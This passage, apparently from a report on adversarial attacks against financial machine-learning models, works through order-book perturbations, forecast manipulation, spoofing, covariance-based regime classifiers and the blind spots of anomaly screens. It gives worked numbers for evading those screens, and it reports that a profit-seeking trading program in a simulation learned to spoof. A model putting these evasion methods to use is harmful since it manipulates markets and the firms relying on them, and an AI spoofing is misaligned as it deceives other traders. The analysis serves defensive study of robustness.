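4. The simulation recalculates the SWA from the altered book and passes it to the model.

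The third step is a simplification. Exchanges typically fill orders at the same price first come, first served, so a small trade might leave the attacker's order waiting at the back of the queue. Other traders also don't react to the new orders, because the rest of the historical data stays unchanged. In a real market, some would respond within the minute, and the attacker would lose control of the pattern.

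The table compares random orders with a budget of more than $2 million to optimised orders with a limit of $100,000. The last column shows the average capital behind a successful optimised attack.

| Share | Model | Accuracy before attack | Change, random orders | Change, optimised orders | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Plain neural network | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
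| Ford | Recurrent network | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Plain neural network | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric | Recurrent network | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Plain neural network | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | Recurrent network | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

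Optimised orders did far more damage than random ones on Ford and General Electric, with a small fraction of the budget. The perturbations were at most 0.6 per cent of the shares on the book. Nvidia was harder to attack because it cost about $180 a share, against $9 for Ford, and had roughly a fifth of the trading volume. Each added share therefore changed the size-weighted average (SWA) by a larger amount, and the attacker couldn't fine-tune it.

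Accuracy before the attack is barely above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models often beat guessing by only a few percentage points, but the predictions of such models are seldom confident. These flips, like those of the Nehemya models, are therefore weak evidence about whether attacks can flip confident predictions.

The average attack cost less than a dollar for each share and model. This cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, excluding fees. It is low mainly because few orders trade within a minute and gains offset losses. A single attack can cost more. If $26,808 worth of orders all traded and the price then moved by 0.1 per cent, the attacker would gain or lose about $27. The attacker also needs enough capital to place the orders.

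Goldblum and colleagues say these attacks are not a realistic threat, because the attacker knows the model, sees the whole minute in advance and knows what the price will do next. They therefore also computed fixed sequences of orders on a surrogate model, each designed to produce one chosen prediction, and applied them to new Ford data. Among predictions that were correct and not already what the attacker wanted, a sequence computed on the plain neural network flipped 11.9 per cent of the linear model's and 40.5 per cent of the recurrent network's, while adding 0.8 per cent to the shares on the book. The recurrent network had looked the most robust on Ford when the researchers attacked it directly, so its gradients probably masked its weakness.

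Some of the sequences make sense to a human. In one, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which creates a dip in the SWA. Goldblum and colleagues think the models had learned that prices tend to return to their average after such swings.

Ataiefard and Hemmati used a simulated market that reacts to orders. Their attacker is a trading program that observes the state of the market and the victim's decisions and learns which trades make the victim lose money. It cut the profits of three trading programs, the last from an industrial partner, by an average of 139, 94 and 86 per cent respectively. A cut of more than 100 per cent means a loss. But the attacker trained against its victim and was rewarded for changing the victim's internal action probabilities, which a rival firm would not normally reveal.

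### Forecast slopes and hedging losses

An attacker who wants people to buy a share may care more about the trend of a forecast than about its accuracy. Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a network that uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20, after training it on 360 shares from the S&P 500. The attack adjusts past prices to minimise

c · exp(−t · d · m),

where m is the slope of the forecast, t is +1 for an upward trend or −1 for a downward one, and c and d are constants. With t = +1, the expression shrinks as the slope rises, so each step makes the forecast steeper.

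An attack that could change each daily price by up to 2 per cent of the share's median price doubled the slope between the first and last points of the forecast, from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day. The average forecast error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26, so a firm that monitors only that error could miss the attack. A standard attack designed to maximise the error raised it to $3.38 but left the slope almost unchanged.

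The changes are large by the standards of the other experiments. Two per cent is about a hundred times the change in the Nehemya study. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the slope still rose by 30 per cent, to 4.4 cents a day. Daily closing prices are also public, so anyone could check the altered history. Luszczynski tested only one forecasting model and gave the attacker full access to it.

A bank that sells an option owes its buyer a payment that depends on a future share price, and it holds other assets to offset the risk. In deep hedging, a neural network determines how much the bank holds at each date. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) alters simulated price paths to make these holdings as costly as possible. The attack's budget limits the average change across all the paths, so the attack can concentrate on the paths where it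 does the most harm.

The hedging loss, which measures the average result in the worst cases, was 1.928 before the attack. It rose to 1.964 with a budget of 0.01, 2.136 with 0.05, 2.447 with 0.1 and 8.07 with 0.5. At a budget of 0.01, the loss rose by 1.9 per cent, while the covariance matrix of the price paths changed by 0.14, or 0.04 per cent of its overall size of about 386. He and colleagues describe the change in the matrix as minor for budgets below 0.1, where the loss rose by up to 11 per cent. That range does not include the fourfold increase at 0.5.

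Here the matrix only summarizes the paths and is not an input to the network. The altered path determines both the network's inputs and what the hedge earns, whereas an altered feed would change only the inputs. The experiment is therefore a stress test of how badly the strategy does in a slightly different market, and no outsider could carry it out by tampering with data.

### Spoofing and the Oslo day traders

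Spoofing means placing orders to fake supply or demand, usually intending to cancel them before they trade. Manipulators did this long before anyone computed adversarial perturbations, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it illegal in the United States. Goldblum and colleagues regard spoof orders as hand-made adversarial perturbations. Like spoof orders, some of their optimised orders clustered at the edges of the order book, away from the best prices.

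Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain why spoofers avoid the best price. Many traders predict the next price move from the imbalance between the shares wanted at the best buying price, B, and those offered at the best selling price, S:

(B − S) / (B + S).

If buyers want 100 shares and sellers offer 300, the imbalance is −0.5. A fake order to buy another 500 changes it to +0.33, but if a seller accepts that order, the spoofer can end up with 500 shares he didn't want. An order further from the best price is less likely to trade and can still influence other traders. Fabre and Challet estimated that 31 per cent of large orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase could have spoofed the market, regardless of the traders' intent.

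A trading program can also learn to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program whose only goal was profit did so, provided it could place and cancel orders.

In the clearest documented case of people exploiting a trading algorithm with real orders, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently noticed how the US broker Timber Hill's program set its prices. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports that the case began in November 2007 and involved three companies listed in Oslo. TradeWinds reports that the program failed to distinguish large trades from small ones. The traders could push up its price for a thinly traded share by buying smaller and smaller lots, then sell their holding at a profit.

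Suppose the program raises its price by 0.20 kroner after every purchase, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner and then makes nine purchases of 10 shares each, which take the price to 102. He has paid 109,090 kroner for 1,090 shares and can sell them together for 111,180, a profit of 2,090 before fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The small purchases cost him little, but each raises the price as much as the first purchase did.

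The two men made about $50,000. They had no surrogate model or gradients. Information Age quotes Larsen as saying the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it. The reports don't describe Timber Hill's program as a trained model. It may have followed a fixed rule, in which case this was not strictly an evasion attack. The case still shows that outsiders can learn an algorithm's weakness by trading with it, and that small orders can be enough to exploit that weakness.

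A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences and fines. They won on appeal, and prosecutors then took the case to the Supreme Court (Finextra, *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*). In May 2012 it upheld the acquittal by three votes to two (Supreme Court of Norway, 2012). The majority held that the conduct fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation but was not unlawful, because the market seemed to accept the practice and the men had reacted to an inefficiency. The men had also acted openly and given no false information, whereas spoofers' orders misrepresent what they intend to trade.

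## Regime classifiers: why a few basis points in a covariance matrix can be enough

The trading models described so far mostly forecast one share at a time, whereas a regime classifier labels the whole market, often from a covariance matrix. How easily an attacker could change the label depends largely on what the classifier computes from the matrix. Some calculations are thousands of times more sensitive to a change in one part of the matrix than to an equal change in another, while others are equally sensitive to every part.

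### What regime models do with the matrix

The turbulence index scores how unusual a day's returns are, given the recent past:

score = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ).

Here r is the list of the day's returns, μ the list of their recent averages, and Σ⁻¹ the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. The score is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. It equals the sum, over the principal directions of the matrix, of the squared deviation from the average along each direction divided by that direction's eigenvalue. A move of half a per cent therefore adds much more to the score in a direction where such moves are rare than in one where they are common.

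Jing and Rocha (2026), in *When market boundaries weaken*, compute this index for 381 cryptocurrencies, currencies and American shares. They classify each day as low- or high-turbulence according to whether the previous day's score exceeded a threshold. Because they re-estimate the matrix from recent returns, it is part of the model's input, and someone who can alter recent prices can alter the matrix.

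A hidden Markov model assumes that the market switches between unobserved states and estimates which state it is in. *HQNN-CL* (2026), a forecasting system, uses three states (low volatility, transition and high volatility) and gives each state k a bell-shaped distribution with its own full covariance matrix. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of an observation x in state k is

−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ) − ½ ln det Σₖ.

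The first term is the distance score again. The second contains the logarithm of every eigenvalue, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. In this case the model learned the matrices in training, so altering them would be poisoning, and an evasion attack can change only the observation.

*A Riemannian Network for SPD Matrix Learning* (Huang and Van Gool, 2016) introduced SPDNet, a neural network that takes a whole matrix as input, for recognising images and videos. Its layers compress the matrix, raise small eigenvalues to a floor, and finally replace each eigenvalue with its logarithm so that ordinary network layers can use the result.

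Other classifiers group similar periods. *Market Regime Detection via Realized Covariances* (Bucci, 2021) clusters monthly covariance matrices. *Uncovering the Dynamics of Correlation Structures Relative to the Collective Market Motion* (Heckens, Krause and Guhr, 2020) clusters correlation matrices by the straight-line (L2) distance between them.

The table shows how three calculations change when an eigenvalue L falls by 3 basis points. Straight-line distance depends on L, SPDNet on log L, and the turbulence index on 1/L.

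| Calculation | Size of the response per unit of L | L falls from 796 to 793 | L falls from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| ln L | 1/L | −0.004 | −1.39 |
| 1/L | 1/L² | +0.000005 | +0.75 |

### Two funds that move almost as one

Suppose two funds track nearly the same index. Each has an annual volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. Each fund's variance is 0.2² = 0.04, or 400 basis points, and their covariance is 0.99 × 400 = 396 basis points. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 400 + 396 = 796 for the two funds moving together and 400 − 396 = 4 for the spread between them.

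An attacker now lowers both variances by 1.5 basis points and raises the covariance by the same amount. Each entry changes by less than 0.4 per cent, but the smaller eigenvalue falls by three quarters.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each fund | 400 | 398.5 |
| Covariance | 396 | 397.5 |
| Correlation | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Larger eigenvalue | 796 | 796 |
| Smaller eigenvalue | 4 | 1 |

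Consider a day on which one fund rises by 0.21 per cent and the other falls by 0.21 per cent, which is a move of 0.30 per cent along the spread direction. The average returns are close enough to zero to ignore. The turbulence score follows in three steps:

1. Convert the eigenvalue to a daily figure. A variance of 4 basis points a year, divided by 252 trading days, gives a daily standard deviation of 12.6 basis points along the spread.
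2. Divide the day's move by that figure. A move of 30 basis points is 2.4 standard deviations.
3. Square the result, which gives a score of 5.7.

With the altered matrix, the daily standard deviation is only 6.3 basis points, so the same move is 4.8 standard deviations and scores 22.7. If returns follow a bell curve, the score for two assets exceeds 9.2 on 1 per cent of days, so a classifier might label anything above 9.2 as stressed. A score of at least 5.7 has about a 6 per cent chance of occurring, and a score of at least 22.7 about a 0.001 per cent chance, so the classifier's output changes from unremarkable to near-certain stress. These percentages are rough because real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the score quadruples whatever the distribution.

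The altered matrix also affects later days. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 16 per cent of ordinary days would score above 9.2, instead of 1 per cent, so a fund that sold shares on each alarm would sell about one day in six.

The opposite change can hide stress, though less effectively. On a day when the spread moves by 0.40 per cent, the original matrix gives a score of 10.1, which is over the limit. If the attacker raises both variances by 1.5 and lowers the covariance by 1.5, the smaller eigenvalue rises from 4 to 7 and the score drops to 5.8. This divides the score by 1.75, whereas subtracting 3 from the original eigenvalue multiplies it by 4.

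Covariance matrices in practice can be as uneven as the one for the two nearly identical funds. A common measure of this unevenness is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 199 for the two funds. *From Efficient Frontier to Fragile Frontier* (2026), a study of portfolio sensitivity, reports about 239 for its sample covariance matrix. Larger matrices often contain some combination of assets that has hardly moved, even when no two assets are near-copies. Crises can make this worse. *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) describes how correlations surge in a crisis until one market-wide movement can dominate, which leaves the matrix close to having no inverse. The sensitivity to small changes may therefore be greatest during a crisis, when a fund most needs the right label.

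### From the matrix back to prices

An attacker would normally have to change the matrix by changing the returns used to compute it. Each day's returns have a common part, which both funds share, and a spread part, in which they move in opposite directions. Halving the spread part on every day in the window divides the spread variance by four, from 4 to 1, and leaves the common part unchanged. The spread part has a standard deviation of 12.6 basis points, so halving it changes the daily return along the spread by a root mean square of 6.3 basis points, and each fund's daily return by 6.3/√2, or about 4.5 basis points.

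These daily changes accumulate in the price. If they are independent from day to day, each fund's altered price would typically drift about a third of one per cent from the true price over a 60-day window. Someone who compared the altered history with a public record would therefore see a larger gap than the daily figure suggests. An attacker who tampers with a data feed also has to keep altering it for most of the window, or rewrite returns that the firm has already stored. Moving the prices with real orders looks harder still, since other traders profit from closing gaps between near-identical funds.

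Changing only the current day's prices may be easier. With the true matrix, the spread has to move by 38 basis points instead of 30 to reach the limit of 9.2, so to just cross it, the attacker would need to add about 6 basis points to one fund's return and subtract 6 from the other's. Matching the score of 22.7 would take about 21 basis points per fund. The attacker can therefore make a large change on one day or a small one on every day. The small daily changes distort all later scores until the altered days leave the window.

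### When the matrix is fixed in training

In a hidden Markov model, the current day's observation is the attacker's main way in, and the model's memory makes it harder to use. Suppose a model takes the two funds' daily returns. Its calm state has the original matrix, and in its stressed state both volatilities are twice as high with the same correlation. The chance of switching from calm to stressed is 2 per cent a day, and the model is certain that yesterday was calm. The logit of the probability that today is stressed is then

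ln(0.02/0.98) + 0.375 × score − 1.39,

where the score is the squared distance from the calm state. The factor 0.375 arises because the same returns count a quarter as much under the stressed state's larger variances, and −1.39 comes from the two determinants.

On the day the spread moves 30 basis points, the logit is −3.15 and the probability of stress is 4 per cent. The score must rise from 5.7 to 14.1 for that probability to pass one half. The attacker can do this by moving the two funds' returns 12 basis points each in opposite directions. Moving them in the same direction would take 3.6 per cent each, about 30 times as much. To get a confident label, with a stress probability of 0.95, the attacker must move each return about 20 basis points, again in opposite directions.

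This is an ordinary evasion attack, because the attacker changes only one day's input. The trained covariance matrix determines which changes are effective. A confident flip again needs a larger change than a marginal one, but both are well within either fund's normal daily movement, which has a standard deviation of 126 basis points.

*Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026) describes an investment process in which a Gaussian hidden Markov model labels the market bullish, neutral or bearish, partly from share returns and volatility. The model's features are summaries of past data, so an attacker would have to work out how price changes affect them, as a card fraudster does with a bank's aggregates.

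### Models that take logarithms

Taking the logarithm of the covariance matrix amplifies the two-fund attack less than inverting the matrix does, but the effect is still large. The logarithm of the smaller eigenvalue falls from 1.39 to 0, and the larger eigenvalue does not change. The attack changes no entry by more than 1.5 basis points, yet it moves the logarithm of the matrix as far as raising both funds' volatility from 20 to about 33 per cent, which would be a very visible rise in market volatility.

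*Geometric turbulence* (Camara, Gaba and Mabanza Nsiloulou, 2026) uses this scale for a crisis indicator. The indicator is the speed of a path fitted to the logarithms of successive covariance matrices for ten shares. The paper tests a strategy that halves its share holdings when the indicator is unusually high. From 2006 to 2024, the strategy reduced the largest fall from a peak by 2.5 percentage points, but it also reduced the annual return by 1.4 percentage points. A false alarm would cost a fund using this strategy money even if nothing happened in the market.

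Orton and Gebbie (2024), in *Representation Learning for Regime Detection in Block Hierarchical Financial Markets*, used SPDNet to classify market regimes from correlation matrices. They used the returns of the 60 largest shares on the Johannesburg exchange from 2000 to 2023. They labelled each matrix using the Sharpe ratio, which compares the return with its volatility. A matrix was labelled stressed if the ratio was below −0.5, normal if it was between −0.5 and 2.0, and rally if it was above 2.0.

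Using correlations instead of covariances removes the effect of overall volatility but not the sensitivity. The two funds' correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, and the attack lowers the smaller one to 0.0025. Its logarithm falls by 1.38, almost exactly as before. SPDNet has some protection. Orton and Gebbie's networks compress the matrix from 60 rows to 20 or fewer, which can raise the smallest eigenvalue but cannot lower it. The eigenvalue floor then limits the remaining sensitivity. For example, with a floor of 5 basis points, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 would both become 5, and the attack would have no effect.

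It is also unclear what an attack on these networks would show. SPDNet and three variants classified 69 to 72 per cent of the Johannesburg matrices correctly, but SPDNet's confusion matrix shows that it labelled most stressed and rally periods as normal. An attacker who wanted a stressed market to look normal would often not need to change the input. A more elaborate network, U-SPDNet, reached 98.9 per cent, but a trading strategy based on its labels did worse than an equally weighted portfolio in a test covering 2008 to 2012. Orton and Gebbie warn that accuracy alone is misleading because the models overfit.

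### Evidence from portfolio weights

Minimum-variance portfolios, which hold the mix of assets with the lowest estimated variance, provide more direct evidence about inverting a covariance matrix. Without limits on the holdings, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where Σ is the covariance matrix and 1 is a column of ones, so an error in Σ affects the weights through the same inverse that the turbulence index uses.

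In *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios*, Ovalle, Laird and colleagues (2026) simulated two assets with volatilities of 0.99 and 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Every day for 250 days, they estimated the covariance matrix from the last 63 days and recalculated the portfolio, without allowing negative holdings. The true matrix never changed, but the portfolio kept switching between the assets. Average daily turnover was 14.23 per cent, counting purchases and sales separately, so about 7 per cent of the fund moved from one asset to the other each day.

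Their formula explains the switching. With the true values, the portfolio should hold only the asset with the lower volatility. If the estimate of that asset's volatility rises from 0.99 to 1, the best mix becomes half and half. If it rises to 1.01, an error of 2 per cent, the portfolio should hold only the other asset.

Sampling noise alone caused these switches, and an attacker making a change of the same size could choose its direction. Ovalle and colleagues also found switching among three assets with a correlation of only 0.48 and volatilities of 1, 1.8 and 2, because the true parameters lie close to the point where the third asset enters the portfolio. Fragility can therefore come from closeness to a decision boundary as well as from high correlation. When they used real monthly returns for Visa, Mastercard, three oil companies, Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and removed the market-wide movement,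 Mastercard and the oil companies repeatedly entered and left the portfolio.

Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, works out which errors matter when negative holdings are allowed. Let w be the correct weights, ŵ the weights from the erroneous matrix, and E the error in the matrix. For small errors,

ŵ − w ≈ −(I − w1ᵀ) Σ⁻¹ E w,

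where I is the identity matrix. The error affects the weights only through the product Ew, which has one entry per asset. If those entries are all equal, the weights do not move to first order, however much the rest of the matrix changes.

The two-fund attack is such a case. The correct portfolio is split equally between the funds, and for each fund the lower variance and the higher covariance cancel, so Ew is zero. A different change of the same size, raising one variance by 1.5 basis points and lowering the other by the same amount, makes Ew nonzero.

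| Change to the matrix | Smaller eigenvalue | Turbulence score | Minimum-variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 5.7 | 50/50 |
| Both variances −1.5, covariance +1.5 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 50/50 |
| One variance +1.5, the other −1.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 31/69 |

An attack designed for a regime classifier may therefore leave a portfolio built from the same matrix unchanged, and an attack designed for the portfolio may leave the regime label unchanged. A firm that tests only its portfolio weights could miss an error that changes the label.

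Fonseca also proves that the extra variance from using the wrong weights is exactly (ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w). For the 31/69 portfolio, this is 0.28 basis points on top of 398, an increase of 0.07 per cent. The fund has needlessly moved 19 per cent of its money, but its risk has hardly changed because the two funds it holds are such close substitutes. A wrong regime label can do more damage, since a fund may respond to it by selling much of what it holds. Fonseca also gives a general upper bound on the extra variance, but the proof treats the size of Σ⁻¹ as a constant, although it grows as the smallest eigenvalue of Σ shrinks. The exact formula and the small-error formula do not have this problem.

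*Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (Cetingoz and Lehalle, 2025) reaches a similar result for errors in the principal directions. Suppose an error turns one direction slightly towards the direction with the largest eigenvalue, 796. If expected returns are equally strong along the directions involved, the paper's formula implies that the portfolio moves 200 times as far when the turned direction has an eigenvalue of 4 as when it has an eigenvalue of 400.

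### Five hundred assets

A covariance matrix for p assets has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, because the covariance of A with B equals that of B with A. For 500 assets, that is 125,250 entries. Even a classifier that never inverts the matrix could be sensitive to many tiny changes in it, because their effects can add up, as the effects of small shifts in many features do in a linear credit model.

Suppose a classifier takes a weighted sum of the matrix's 125,250 distinct entries, and a change of one basis point in any entry shifts the logit by 0.001. If an attacker moves every entry by 0.05 basis points in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by 125,250 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 6.3. That would raise the probability of stress from 5 to 96 per cent. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the logit by 0.02.

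Real data would not allow all of these changes. Sixty days of returns on 500 assets contain 30,000 numbers, so an attacker who changes the returns cannot set all 125,250 entries of the covariance matrix independently. The matrix also cannot have a negative eigenvalue, because no combination of assets can have a negative variance. An attacker who edits the matrix directly, one entry at a time, could easily break that rule. The calculation is therefore an upper limit on the damage, and how much is achievable depends on how the classifier's weights are arranged.

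Small eigenvalues are also easier to change when there are more assets. If a principal direction has holdings of equal size in n assets, some positive and some negative, then changing every entry of the matrix by e can shift that direction's eigenvalue by n × e. A shift of 3 basis points needed changes of 1.5 basis points with two funds, but needs only 0.006 with 500 assets. Halving the movement along that direction changes each asset's daily return by about 0.3 basis points with 500 assets, compared with 4.5 with two funds. However, the attacker has to alter all 500 price series together.

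### Models that barely react

The argument does not apply to every regime classifier. The two-fund attack leaves the larger eigenvalue at 796, so if a model uses only the largest eigenvalue, a common measure of market-wide movement, its output does not change.

Models based on average correlation are also hardly affected. Heckens and colleagues divided 2002 to 2016 into 87 periods of 42 trading days and sorted the correlation matrices of 262 American shares into four market states. The states differ mainly in their average correlation, which is 0.24, 0.36, 0.46 and, in the state that corresponds to crises, 0.65. The two-fund attack raises one correlation from 0.990 to 0.997. Even if every correlation rose by that much, the change would be less than a tenth of the smallest gap between two states, so it could relabel only a period that was already close to a boundary. In a second analysis,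 Heckens and colleagues removed the market-wide movement from the matrices before clustering them. In one version, the states have average correlations of at most 0.002, so differences in average correlation no longer make the labels hard to change, but the straight-line distance used for clustering still gives small eigenvalues no extra weight.

A hidden Markov model without covariances is also much less exposed. *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026) describes such a model, in which each feature has its own variance in each state. If the model for the two funds worked that way, each fund would have to move by 3.3 per cent to raise the probability of stress to one half. Under the full covariance matrix, a total move of 0.33 per cent in opposite directions is enough. However, the simpler model would also miss genuine stress that first appears when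 two assets that normally move together diverge.

Firms usually stabilise a matrix before inverting it, and sometimes they have to. With 262 shares and 42 days of returns, for example, 221 of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Some fixes also happen to weaken attacks. In *From Efficient Frontier to Fragile Frontier*, filtering out noise lowers the condition number from 239 to 85. If the two-fund matrix had a condition number of 85, taking 3 basis points off its smaller eigenvalue would multiply the score by about 1.5 instead of 4.

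Adding a small constant, called a ridge, to every variance can also help, but its effect depends on the units. Camara and colleagues add 0.000001 to the variances of raw daily returns, which is more than half the two funds' smaller eigenvalue of 0.0000016. With that ridge, the attack would raise the turbulence score from 3.5 to 6.4, which is still below 9.2. Jing and Rocha add ten times as much, 0.00001, but to standardised returns, for which the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.01. Their ridge therefore has almost no effect, and any protection comes from shrinkage, which pulls the whole matrix towards a simpler one.

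### The nearest published attacks

Searches of preprints found no attack on a financial regime classifier that uses a covariance matrix, so the argument that such classifiers are vulnerable rests on algebra and related experiments.

The closest of these comes from brain-computer interfaces. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked a speller that lets people type by thought. It flashes the rows and columns of a grid of 36 characters and detects the brain's response when the character the user wants lights up. The classifier computes covariance matrices from the electrical signals at the scalp, maps them with a matrix logarithm, much as SPDNet does, to a flat space where ordinary statistics apply, and passes the result to a logistic regression.

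Zhang and colleagues computed fixed patterns from training data and added them to new signals. The speller then produced the attacker's chosen character more than 90 per cent of the time on average. The patterns had less than a hundredth of the signal's energy, and random noise with the same energy had almost no effect. The two-fund attack is even smaller by this measure, since the change in returns has one eight-hundredth of the variance of the returns.

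They also attacked a speller that identifies characters by how fast they flicker, using a calculation that includes the inverse of a covariance matrix of the signals. The attack succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time for six of the eight people tested. The signals of the other two were somewhat resistant. The experiments show that classifiers built on covariances can be very sensitive to changes designed to fool them and almost immune to random ones. However, Zhang and colleagues do not trace the effect to small eigenvalues. They also knew the first speller's model well enough to compute gradients through it, and they could freely add any pattern to the signals, whereas changing market prices takes money or access to a data feed.

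The deep-hedging experiment by He and colleagues is closer in subject but reveals less about the mechanism. They measured the small change in the covariance matrix by straight-line distance, which does not show which eigenvalue moved. The two-fund attack is also small by that measure, at 3 basis points out of 796, or 0.4 per cent.

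## Why anomaly screens miss small adversarial changes

An anomaly screen usually has no access to the original version of a record, so it cannot measure the perturbation. Instead, it scores how unusual the record is compared with past data and flags any record that scores above a limit. The bank sets this limit by choosing a false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary records it is willing to flag. Because the score depends on the chosen measure of unusualness, a record that is rare under one measure may be common under another.

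Anomaly screens can catch small changes and miss large ones. If the instalment in a loan record is a few dollars too high, the record fails a simple arithmetic check. But when the loan officer cut a customer's debts from €23,000 to €10,000, the application looked ordinary, because plenty of honest customers owe €10,000.

### What each kind of screen measures

A range rule rejects values outside fixed limits, and a z-score rule flags any value more than, say, three standard deviations from its average. Both check one feature at a time. With the Lending Club standard deviation of $70,271, a z-score rule flags a stated income only if it exceeds the average by more than $210,000. It never flags a low income, because the lower limit is below zero. Checking many features also causes more false alarms. If 50 independent features follow bell curves, about one ordinary record in eight has at least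 one value beyond three standard deviations. To flag only one in a hundred, the bank would have to widen the limit to 3.7 standard deviations.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations, so it can flag an unusual combination of values even when each value is ordinary, as when one of two near-identical funds rises on a day the other falls.

An isolation forest is a set of trees that split the data at random. Each split picks a feature and then a cut-off somewhere between that feature's lowest and highest values. Records far from the rest tend to end up alone after only a few splits. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, gives the score as

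2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the record, and c is a constant that depends on the sample size (10.2 for 256 records). A record isolated after five splits scores 0.71, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5. Random cut-offs make the forest insensitive to small changes in features with a wide range. If a sample includes the Lending Club borrower with an income of almost $11 million, the chance that a first cut on income falls between $48,000 and $50,000 is about one in 5,500. Very extreme records can cause trouble too. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025) points out that a new record far outside the training data simply falls into some existing branch, because the forest chose its splits without it.

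An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the record from them. After training on ordinary data, it rebuilds ordinary records well, so a large rebuilding error suggests an anomaly. The error stays small if an attacker changes a record in ways that follow patterns the network has learned to reproduce.

Confidence cut-offs use the model's own output. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) defines the ambiguity of a prediction as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability. Ambiguity is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.30 at p = 0.15 and 0.008 at p = 0.004. A screen that flags ambiguous cases can therefore catch attacks that stop at a boundary near 0.5, but it is less likely to flag wrong answers as the model's confidence in them rises.

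Some detectors are classifiers trained to separate ordinary records from attacked ones. They learn to recognize traces of the attacks in their training data, but a different attack may not leave the same traces. Lenders also monitor drift indices, which compare a batch of applications with an earlier batch and do not assess individual records.

### Screening the altered two-fund matrix

The attack on the two-fund covariance matrix lowered both variances by 1.5 basis points and raised the covariance by the same amount. If the firm estimates the matrix from 250 days of normally distributed returns, the standard error of each variance is √(2/250), or about 9 per cent, of the variance itself. The same formula applies to each eigenvalue.

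| Quantity | Original | Altered | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each fund | 400 | 398.5 | 35.8 | 0.04 |
| Covariance | 396 | 397.5 | 35.6 | 0.04 |
| Larger eigenvalue | 796 | 796 | 71.2 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.9900 | 0.9975 | 0.0013 | 6 |
| Smaller eigenvalue | 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 8.4 |

A screen that checks the variances and the covariance must tolerate chance movements of 36 basis points or more, so it cannot detect a shift of 1.5 basis points. The altered matrix also passes a validity check because it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalue. Adding up the changes over all entries, as the deep-hedging study did, doesn't help either. But the change is obvious in the smaller eigenvalue, and even in the correlation if the firm knows how precise its correlation estimate is.

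The margin of 8.4 standard errors is optimistic because the volatility of the gap between two real funds changes over time. With only 60 days of data, the fall would be 4.1 standard errors. A firm would do better to compare the smallest eigenvalue with its past values than with a textbook formula.

Screens that check each day's returns do worse, because the attack makes every day look more ordinary. It halves the gap between the two funds' returns, which changes each return by about 4.5 basis points, far too little to trigger a z-score rule. Measured against the true covariance matrix, the average squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 2 to 1.25. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder that keeps only the funds' common movement would fall by three quarters. The attack therefore never sets off an alarm that has only an upper limit. Over 250 days, though, the squared distances would add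 up to about 312 instead of the expected 500, six standard errors too low, so a check for data that are too regular would catch the attack.

### When the Mahalanobis distance is no help

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss a change that matters. Suppose a bank screens records with 50 features, measured in standard deviations after removing correlations. A typical record is then √50, or about 7.07, from the average, and 1 per cent of ordinary records are further away than 8.73.

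An attacker changes a record by a distance of 2 in the direction that lowers a linear risk score fastest. The score falls by two population standard deviations, enough to move an applicant of average risk into the safest 2.3 per cent. If the change is at right angles to the record's deviation from the average, the record's distance from the average rises only from √50 ≈ 7.07 to √(50 + 4) ≈ 7.35.

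The distance may even fall. If an applicant's risk score starts two standard deviations above the average, the same change brings it back to the average, and her distance from the average record drops from 7.07 to √46 = 6.78. A change twice as large would put her score in the safest 2.3 per cent and return her distance to 7.07. Changing a fraudulent payment to look more like ordinary payments can reduce its distance in the same way.

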